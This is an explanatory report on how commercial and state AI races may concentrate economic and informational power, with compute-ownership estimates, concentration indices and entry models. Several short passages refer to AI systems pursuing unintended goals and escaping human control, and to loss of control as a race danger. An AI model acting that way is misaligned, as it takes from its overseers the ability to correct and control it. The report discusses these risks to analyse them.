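# How AI competition may concentrate economic and informational power in a few companies and security agencies

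## The claim, the companies and the agencies

A few companies design the chips, own the data centres and build the models that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and the governments of the United States and China treat their own companies' progress as a matter of national security. Critics argue that this competition will give the few companies and security agencies that can keep up control over much of the economy and much of what people can see and know.

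The worry predates ChatGPT. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that both the rhetoric of an AI race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) listed concentration of power alongside military uses of AI. By 2023 an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and some signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) said that power was gathering in very few companies. The idea of a race is still disputed, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge collected essays against treating AI as a zero-sum contest.

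### From chips to assistants

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers that starts with chip designers. Large models need specialised processors that do huge numbers of calculations at once. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their chips provide the large majority of the world's compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. In the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres, more than twice its data-centre revenue a year earlier. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, although Epoch AI names Anthropic as an outside customer for Google's chips from 2026.

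Designers send their plans to foundries, factories that make chips for other companies. Counterpoint Research (2026) put the Taiwanese company TSMC at 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6 percent and SMIC of China at 5 percent. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including phone processors, not just AI chips. But Counterpoint attributes TSMC's recent growth to its most advanced production lines and to the packaging that joins processors to memory, and AI demand for both exceeds supply.

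The finished chips go into data centres. The largest owners in the United States, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta are major cloud companies, so they rent part of their capacity to others. CoreWeave, a smaller company, also rents compute to AI developers.

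Model developers rent compute from these owners or, in some cases, are part of the same company. They train large models on broad data, and other people can adapt these foundation models to many tasks. A frontier developer is one whose models are at or near the highest current level of capability. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* adds that the two companies own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to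 parent companies with huge fleets of chips, but this does not guarantee them access. Google, for example, rents out a large part of its compute or gives it to other divisions. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have less compute but still compete worldwide on what their models can do. Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

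The chain ends with products built on foundation models. Most people use these models through an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or through a feature in a search engine or office program. Businesses mostly connect their own software to a model over the internet and pay by use. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that this gives the model's owner a kind of upstream control, because many applications depend on a few models that their makers can reprice, alter or withdraw.

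Some companies work at several stages of the AI supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, owns data centres, develops Gemini and places it in its own search engine. It outsources only chip fabrication. Google also rents compute to Anthropic, so it is both Anthropic's supplier and its competitor.

### Security agencies

In this report, "security agencies" means military, intelligence and internal security bodies, and the offices that act for them. In the United States they include the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation; in China, the People's Liberation Army and the ministries of state security and public security. The term also covers an office that buys software for an army, and an export-control office when it blocks a chip sale on security grounds. It excludes competition authorities and data-protection regulators.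 The distinction matters because security agencies can keep their work secret from the public, and often from most of the legislature, in a way that other public bodies cannot.

The agencies' relationship with the companies varies by country. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that the American government paid for much of the research behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private companies now drive AI. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. American agencies therefore need the companies' technology, but they can also put pressure on the companies. After a quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, while the US military was using its model Claude to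 support operations in Iran. In China, Segal writes, companies and the state do not always share interests, but the Communist Party is in command, and a policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of commercial technology to the army.

### Economic and informational power

Economic power is the ability to set the terms on which others buy, sell, work or invest. A cloud company has it when a developer must accept its prices because no other supplier has enough chips available. Segal raises the possibility that technology companies could also cut a weak state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. States can hold economic power too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that this power will come to depend mainly on AI chips. It argues that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, whoever owns the chips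 can turn capital directly into labour, and the size of a state's population will matter less.

Informational power is the ability to see what others do, or to shape what they learn, without being equally exposed. Two neighbours who can see into each other's windows have no informational power over each other, because both are equally exposed. A company has a good deal of informational power if it stores millions of private conversations with its assistant while its users know little about how it trained the assistant or what it does with the records. So does a police force that can trace anyone's movements through cameras when nobody outside the force can check whom it traces.

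Economic and informational power can exist separately. TSMC has great economic power but learns almost nothing about the private lives of the people who use its chips. An intelligence service may know a great deal about a population without selling it anything. Many observers worry about the combination. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagined the three largest AI companies amassing a critical quantity of data and selling it to a government, which then used it to surveil citizens who had no part in the deal.

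### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration is a shift of control to fewer holders who face weaker checks from everyone else. Both conditions are necessary, so a merger of five companies into two does not qualify if regulators, courts and customers can discipline the two as well as they could the five. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme version, a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. The world is far from that today. No company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter.

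Power concentration differs from income inequality, though the survey of 272 experts puts them under one heading. Power concentration concerns who makes decisions rather than how much people have, so the two don't always occur together. For example, 80,000 Hours considers a world where AI makes almost everyone materially rich by today's standards but leaves them without any say in how their society runs.

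A large market share is also weaker evidence of power than it looks, because it records past sales. A seller's ability to dictate terms depends on how easily customers can leave, how fast a rival can build a substitute, and what the law allows. A supplier with modest sales can hold more power than a market leader if it controls a chokepoint, a stage that others must pass through and cannot easily replace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that the consequences of concentrated access depend on accountability, on whether anyone can contest decisions, and on how authority works in practice.

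Power can concentrate without a coup, which is the sudden and unlawful seizure of an institution, usually a government. Lawful contracts, mergers and purchases can also move control into fewer hands over years. 80,000 Hours does not treat even a successful seizure of one government as extreme power concentration in itself, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

Finally, the concentration of power can be confused with the danger of an AI system acting against its makers. Much research on AI safety concerns systems that pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. When AI concentrates power, it may work exactly as its operators wish, and the danger comes from who those operators are and who can stop them. The two dangers can share causes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts loss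 of control over AI as one danger of a contest between states, alongside being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war.

### Two races

People use "AI race" to mean two contests, one between companies and one between states. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, talented researchers, data and the chance to set industry standards. A company that loses forfeits revenue and may go out of business. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for military and economic advantage, and a government that falls behind fears for its security. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already noted both contests in 2018, when industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and China was announcing ambitions for global leadership in AI.

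Neither contest fits the word "race" perfectly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the word for competition towards a definite goal, and remark that countries do not race for GDP. The goal they have in mind is AI powerful enough to give one state a decisive strategic advantage over the others. Competition for customers has no such end point. Both contests can still have a race dynamic, in which each competitor speeds up or spends more because it fears falling behind.

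Commercial competition can concentrate power because companies that cannot match the leaders' spending drop out or come to rely on a richer partner. State rivalry concentrates power through political decisions. A government may favour its strongest companies with contracts, restrict the sale of chips abroad, classify research, or relax rules that it believes would slow its side down. In the extreme case, Grey and Segerie note, a state might nationalise its developers, which would end domestic competition. The two contests also reinforce each other, since companies can invoke the foreign rival to resist regulation, a practice that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents in the United States and China.

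### The argument in five premises

Different writers defend different parts of the case. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Racing raises the cost of staying at the frontier. A developer that fears falling behind buys more chips and electricity and hires more researchers. Its rivals respond in kind, and the biggest spender sets the price of a place among the leaders.

2. Rising cost thins the field and makes developers dependent on infrastructure owners. Companies without large revenues or wealthy backers merge, leave, or settle for smaller models. Those that carry on need chips and data centres that only a few suppliers can provide in sufficient quantity.

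3. State rivalry draws security agencies in. A government that expects AI to decide its standing against a foreign rival wants early access to the best models and a say in who else may use them. It offers contracts and protection, and it can also threaten.

4. Control of AI brings control of data and information. Grey and Segerie describe a loop in which more data leads to better models, which attract more users, who generate still more data. The company that runs an assistant also influences what its users read and believe, while an agency with capable models can search through more records than any human staff could.

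5. These powers reinforce each other faster than checks adapt. Wealth buys political influence, influence protects wealth, and control of information makes both harder to challenge. Courts, regulators, voters, journalists and competitors, meanwhile, act at roughly the speed they always have.

If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, a leading company could pull ahead very quickly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this could happen internally, with no outward sign. Such a company might also escape a check that employers have always faced, because it could train its AI workers not to refuse orders, bargain or strike as human staff can.

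The conclusion is that a few companies and security agencies end up controlling AI, and that nobody else can easily take that control back. Not every premise supports both parts. Rising costs and dependence on infrastructure owners could concentrate the industry even if no government took an interest in AI, and state rivalry could bring the agencies in even if dozens of developers survived. But the claim that control will last depends on the fifth premise. Without it, the other four describe an industry with few firms, close ties to the state and a great deal of personal data, which legislatures and courts could still bring under control.

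## How to measure concentration in AI

If racing thins the field, as the first two premises predict, the largest companies should end up with a growing share of the industry. Economists have two standard ways to check this. The concentration ratio adds up the market shares of the largest few firms:

CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ is the percentage share of the largest firm, s₂ that of the second largest, and k the number of firms counted. The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the largest firms compare with one another. The four-firm ratio is 80 whether four firms have 20 percent each or one has 77 percent and the other three have 1 percent each.

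The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers every firm in the market, and squares each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. The four equal firms contribute 1,600 points to the index, while the lopsided group contributes 5,932. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

American competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers. They consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume a merger between competitors illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 guidelines previously set those levels at 2,500 and 200, and it was unclear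 whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies did. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that the 2023 guidelines still shape merger review. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a company that pushes a market's index above 1,800 by winning customers does not trigger it.

### Who owns the compute

The best evidence of rising concentration is in chip ownership. According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers' share of world AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

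No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI builds this figure in stages. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, splits that half using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each customer says it spends on equipment. To add up different chips, it converts each one into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because memory and software also affect how useful a chip is.

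Epoch AI runs its models thousands of times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. It gives no such range for the five companies' 71 percent share, but some of the estimates behind that figure are quite uncertain. For example, it estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The estimates also change as the data improve. An earlier release put the five companies at about two-thirds of world compute, up from roughly 60 percent at the start of 2024. Both releases show a rise, but the share for the start of 2024 was revised by three points, which is large compared with a rise of eight points.

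Smuggling adds further uncertainty, though mostly about China. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5 and 13 percent. The hyperscalers' share would hardly change, because most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

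### Who uses it, and how the index changes

Frontier developers use a much smaller share of the world's compute than the hyperscalers own. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last two columns show each developer's share of two possible markets.

| Developer | Median | 90 percent range | Share of the five | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
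| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Together, these five developers use 6.13 million H100-equivalents. If they were the whole market, their squared percentage shares would be 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, for an HHI of about 2,220. That is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. But most of the score comes from counting only five developers, since even five equal firms, the least concentrated case, would score 2,000.

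The market can also be defined as all the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so with a delay of one quarter about 16 million were running, which is the right total to compare with compute in use. The five developers then have 38 percent of the market and contribute only about 325 points to the HHI. With a delay of two quarters, the total would be 12 million and their contribution about 580 points.

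Other users add little to the index unless some of them are very large. If all the remaining compute were split among users the size of SpaceXAI, the index would be around 560. It would reach 1,000 only if those users were the size of OpenAI.

The choice of market could decide a merger case. If the two smallest developers in the table merged, the HHI would rise by about 326 points in the five-firm market and by 48 in the world market. Regulators would presume the merger illegal only in the five-firm market. The right market depends on what customers and suppliers can substitute. Meta's ad-ranking system doesn't compete with ChatGPT, which supports using the five-firm market. But Meta could move some of the system's chips to its AI laboratory, which supports using the world market.

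The estimates are less certain for some developers than for others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar median, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta do not reveal how much of their compute goes to their laboratories, so their ranges are wide. If DeepMind is at the top of its range and the others are at their medians, the five-firm HHI rises to about 2,450.

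The matching total for owners is 20 million H100-equivalents, because the ownership data count chips when designers sell them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million, a quarter of the world's compute, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. These five add about 1,245 points to the index. CoreWeave, with about 852,000, and SpaceXAI's own data centres, with about 550,000, bring it to 1,270. The index stays below 1,400 even if the remaining owners are as large as they plausibly could be.

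Ownership of AI compute is therefore moderately concentrated by the American standard, whether Google's TPU count is at the low or high end of its range. If the five hyperscalers were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,430. When the market is the whole world, the HHI for ownership of compute is roughly four times the HHI for developers' use of it.

### Owning, renting and depending

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of compute, but they rent it and so hardly count among its owners. A tenant controls only what runs on the chips, and only until its contract ends, when the owner can choose a new customer. Some companies are both owners and tenants. Meta owns a large amount of compute and rents more from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents compute from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers. Ownership can also be shared. Epoch AI attributes some data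 centres to one technology company although outside investors own part of them.

A rental contract can change the concentration of use without changing the concentration of ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Moving just Colossus 1's capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December table would raise the five-firm HHI by about 140 points when measured by use, but leave it unchanged when measured by ownership. In a merger, the U.S. Department of Justice considers a rise of more than 100 points significant.

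Dependence has to be measured separately, by how much each side would suffer if the arrangement ended. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic could not have replaced that much compute quickly, but it also used around 58 percent of all Trainium2 capacity, so Amazon would have had to find other work for many chips. Oracle was in a similar position with OpenAI. About half of the Nvidia compute that Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to a single campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI. A table of market shares would not show that each cloud company and its developer depended on each other.

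Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that the AI laboratories are becoming hyperscalers themselves. If these tenants buy their own data centres, the HHI for owners could fall because there would be more owners. But the leading developers would also depend less on the clouds and be harder for a smaller rival to catch.

### From foundries to assistants

The HHI is far higher among chip suppliers than among the companies that buy the chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 percent of the world total. Google's TPUs made up roughly another 20 percent.

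| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | All contract chipmaking, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC, 75% | Above 5,600 |
| AI chip designers | Compute sold by the end of 2025 | Nvidia, about 65% | About 4,700 |
| Compute owners | Compute bought by the end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 1,270 to 1,400 |
| Frontier developers | World compute in use, end of 2025 | OpenAI, about 11% | 325, plus other users |

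These rows are not exactly comparable, because the foundry share includes phone chips and the designers' shares include chips that Google and Amazon made for their own data centres. Nvidia's share would be above 80 percent if the count excluded Google's TPUs, which few outsiders could buy in 2025. But adjusting for these differences would not close the gap between the layers. A developer in 2025 could choose among several clouds, but most of those clouds relied heavily on Nvidia, and Nvidia and its main competitors relied on TSMC.

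Cloud services are difficult to place in the table because the number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many it rents out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI considers them almost certainly the three largest for AI too. But chip ownership would overstate Google's and Meta's shares of the cloud market. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division, and that half includes compute for its own Gemini models when business customers use them. Meta has no cloud division.

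With consumer assistants, it is hard to decide what to count. OpenAI serves around one billion people, many of whom pay nothing, so revenue is a poor measure of how many people depend on the service. The International Competition Network's *UCWG Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024) points out that a digital service may be free to one group in order to attract another, as when a news site gives readers free articles and sells their attention to advertisers. User numbers don't reflect how much each person uses an assistant, since someone who tries it once a month counts as much as someone who consults it all day. People can also use several assistants, so the shares of users may add up to more than 100 percent, and an HHI calculated from them would be meaningless.

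Spending is a better measure for business use, but developers report it differently. Many firms buy access to models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from the developer. When a customer spends a dollar on Claude this way, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and pays the cloud company its share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 cents of each dollar spent on its models through Microsoft, and since April 2026 it has received no share of that revenue. Market shares based on reported revenue would therefore overstate Anthropic's share of customer spending. A fair comparison would count everything customers paid for each model, whether they paid the developer or a cloud company.

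### Why a snapshot dates quickly

Any figure from December 2025 describes a much smaller industry than the present one. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). By July 2026, more than 60 large sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), which implies a total near 44 million. More than half of the compute that existed in July had not yet been sold at the end of December, and its buyers may have been quite different from earlier buyers.

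In 2025 the frontier developers' compute was growing faster than the world's. OpenAI quadrupled its compute that year, while the global stock tripled. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* calculates that if the two largest users start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them, and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. The HHI would rise even faster than their share because it adds up the squares of each firm's share. Two equal firms would contribute 200 points at the start, which would give a regulator no reason to worry, but 800 after two and a half years and 3,200 after five.

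The essay calls this illustration naive, and there are good reasons not to treat it as a forecast. Once two companies use most of the world's chips, their use cannot keep growing faster than the total. Spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so only an extraordinary economic boom could pay for the same rate of growth much longer. The ownership data is also mixed. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending January 2026, its sales to other data-centre customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers.

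Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard for markets like these, where a single number can be accurate and still mislead. It has six indices:

- market power
- entry and scaling
- innovation
- market mobility
- switching
- access to strategic inputs

Some of these measures can be estimated for frontier AI, but they give conflicting results. One of them is mobility, the turnover among leaders. Anthropic had about 54 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68 percent a year later. Its compute spending has since kept growing faster, at about 4x a year compared with 3x for OpenAI, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's position looks open to challenge, at least by a company that can spend as much as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the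 third quarter of 2026.

That sum makes entry look much harder. A newcomer can build a business on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, but to compete at the frontier it would need a similar budget and a supplier with spare chips. Access to inputs is poor for the same reason. Switching is probably easier for business customers, because the big clouds offer models from several developers, so customers can change models without changing clouds. This weakens the developers' hold on customers but not the clouds'.

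Aoki lets the weights on the six indices vary between technologies and over time. This suits AI, where chips may be the main obstacle one year and electricity the next, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Two regulators could agree on all six readings and still reach opposite conclusions if one gives more weight to how often leaders change and the other to whether new companies can enter. With the HHI, regulators at least get the same result once they agree on how to define the market.

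### Power without a market share

Security agencies barely appear in these figures. An intelligence service that gets a model months before the public may pay nothing for it, and a secret contract adds the same amount to a company's market share as an ordinary one of equal value. Ownership data can also obscure a government's role. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", mostly projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies own. An ownership index counts these projects as the companies' property, whatever rights the government has over the machines.

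Personal data held by an agency has no market share, because the agency does not sell it. If a police force combines phone records, camera images and tax files into one searchable system, its informational power grows but the HHI of every market stays the same. To measure that power, an auditor would need to know how many people the system covers, who can search it, and how often anyone outside the force checks the searches.

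User counts don't measure influence over opinion. Two assistants may have equal numbers of users, but if people ask one to fix spreadsheets and the other to explain an election, only the second has much chance to affect how they vote. An assistant with few users could still matter if journalists or officials rely on it. Researchers can study this influence by comparing what people believe before and after they use an assistant, and by checking whether different assistants shift those beliefs in the same direction.

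## Why a race for better models can leave few developers

Rivalry can push the cost of competing beyond what most AI developers can pay. Under the first two premises of the argument, this could explain the concentration seen in figures for chips and compute, even without mergers, secret agreements or help from governments.

### What a foundation model costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes three kinds of cost for a foundation model. Pre-training, in which the model learns from broad data, costs a large sum before the developer has any customers. The compute to train Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023, cost an estimated $130 million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Running the model costs little per use. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models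 read and write, which was probably close to OpenAI's own cost.

These costs favour large developers. A company that spends $130 million on training has to recover $13 per customer if it has 10 million customers, but only $1.30 if it has 100 million. Economists call this an economy of scale. There is also an economy of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code. A developer that already sells to programmers can enter another market for the price of fine-tuning, while a newcomer serving only that market has to pay for pre-training or rent someone else's model.

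A newcomer also has to spend more than the compute bill, which usually covers only the final training run and not the trial runs before it. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of compute and skilled colleagues, so Korinek and Vipra expect new companies to pay a premium to hire them away from leading developers.

### Will the market tip?

A market tips when one company, or a small group, pulls so far ahead that the others give up. Several digital platforms won their markets this way in the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra ask whether the forces that tipped those markets also exist in AI.

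Economies of scale and scope are similarly large in both. Network effects, which make a service more useful as other people join it, are much weaker in AI. ChatGPT, unlike a social network, works just as well if nobody you know has an account.

More users can help a developer improve its models, and better models can attract more users, but this data feedback may give the leader only a limited advantage. Users' conversations are not the main source of improvement, and the leader's advantage shrinks if each extra conversation improves the model less than the one before. Developers can also use compute to generate artificial training data. But early developers collected text from the web when it was more open. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, and a newcomer may face similar barriers from the start.

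Users' tendency to stay with the assistant they already use has a stronger effect. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. Flat monthly subscriptions add to this inertia because someone who already pays for one assistant has to pay the full price of another to try it.

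Unlike the platforms, AI developers can also use better models to speed up research on the next ones. This feedback loop could matter more than all the other forces driving concentration, but high fixed costs can reduce the number of developers even without it.

### How many developers can survive

In the Cournot model, a standard model of competition, market size and fixed cost together limit the number of developers. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI models whatever the price, which economists call unit-elastic demand. If developers sell a total quantity Q, the price is S/Q. Each of n identical developers chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given.

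A developer that sells q units at a running cost of c each earns (S/Q − c)q before fixed costs. It expands until the revenue from one more unit, after allowing for the lower price on all its other units, equals c:

S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

All the developers are identical, so q = Q/n and the price is cn/(n − 1). The price therefore exceeds the running cost by 1/n of the price. Each developer has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it after running costs, so it earns S/n² before fixed costs.

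New developers enter as long as these earnings exceed the yearly fixed cost F. Entry stops when S/n² = F, which gives:

n = √(S/F)

The formula applies only to two or more developers, because a monopolist facing this kind of demand could raise its price without limit. The table shows three cases with illustrative numbers.

| Customers' spending (S) | Fixed cost of each developer (F) | Developers (n) | Revenue of each |
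|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | $40 billion |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | $80 billion |

When the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of developers only doubles, because each new entrant takes sales from the others and lowers the price. In the last row, the fixed cost quadruples too, so the number of developers does not increase despite the extra $300 billion of spending.

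### Why fixed costs rise with the market

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why the last row might describe a real industry. A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs depend on technology, such as the price of a factory large enough to be efficient. These stay roughly the same as the market grows, so a larger market has room for more companies. Companies choose other sunk costs, mainly advertising and research, to win customers, and Sutton called these endogenous. In a larger market a better product brings in more money, so each company spends more on improving its product, and rivals must keep up or lose customers. Sutton studied twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that those with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even where the market was large.

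A few lines of algebra show how this could work in AI. Suppose developers keep a share m of their revenue after running costs, and a developer that outspends a rival by 1 percent on its models wins β percent more sales than that rival. The most profitable level of spending for each of n equal developers is then:

F = βmS(n − 1)/n²

Fixed cost now rises in proportion to the market. A developer breaks even only if F is no more than its earnings of mS/n. When β is greater than 1, that requires:

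n ≤ β/(β − 1)

The formula no longer includes market size, so if β is 1.25, the market supports at most five developers whether customers spend $100 billion or $400 billion. With m at 20 percent, each of the five would spend $4 billion in the smaller market and $16 billion in the larger one, as the table shows. If β is 2, the limit falls to two developers. If β is 1 or less, only ordinary start-up costs limit the number of developers.

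Much depends on how strongly customers respond to what developers spend. Developers have good reason to think that spending more produces better models. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more training compute, and these make the investment less risky. It is less clear that better models attract many more customers. In November 2024, users who compared answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. Such a small difference may not persuade many people to switch, though it could matter to a business that runs a model thousands of times a day.

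Sutton also showed that fiercer price competition leaves fewer companies in the market. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, two developers sell identical models and every customer buys the cheaper one. They undercut each other until the price only covers the cost of running the model. Neither can recover its training costs, so a company that expects this outcome won't enter against an established rival. If a milder price war halves what each developer earns, to S/2n², the $100 billion market in the table supports three developers instead of five.

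Korinek and Vipra thought that AI was close to Bertrand competition in 2024. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than twenty months, and many observers believed that the leading developers barely covered their running costs. Low prices are good for customers, but they may be driving out the competitors that keep them low. Several young developers gave up their independence that year. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. The rising cost of new models seems to have been an important reason for all three deals.

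Price competition may have eased since then because compute is scarce. A developer without spare chips cannot take over its rivals' customers, however low its price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3 to 4x. This shortage makes the Cournot model, in which companies choose quantities, more realistic than the Bertrand model, in which they choose prices. It also protects the profits of developers that already have compute and makes entry harder for those that don't.

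### Revenue against cost

Customers spent about $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. With that revenue, and the compute bill for Gemini Ultra as the fixed cost, the entry formula gives a plausible n of 4.8. Yet a year later, sixteen laboratories had models better than GPT-4. The formula failed because it counts only current revenue, while investors were paying for a share of a much larger future market. Google and Meta could also pay for their models with advertising profits. The formula therefore describes how many developers can stay in the market once their backers expect a return, but it is little help in predicting how many will enter.

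Both S and F have grown enormously since 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate of spending was nearly $40 billion, about ninety times as much. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. If that rate lasted all year, revenue would have grown about 120-fold in three years. Because the number of developers depends on the square root of S/F, the market would have room for only about 15 percent more of them than in 2023.

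This is close to what Sutton's theory predicts, but Anthropic's figures probably exaggerate how fast fixed costs have risen. Part of its spending goes to running models for customers, and in 2023 it was a small company catching up with larger ones. At OpenAI's slower rate of 3x a year, costs would grow 27-fold in three years, and a 120-fold rise in revenue would support roughly twice as many developers. Either way, the number of developers the market can support has grown far more slowly than the market.

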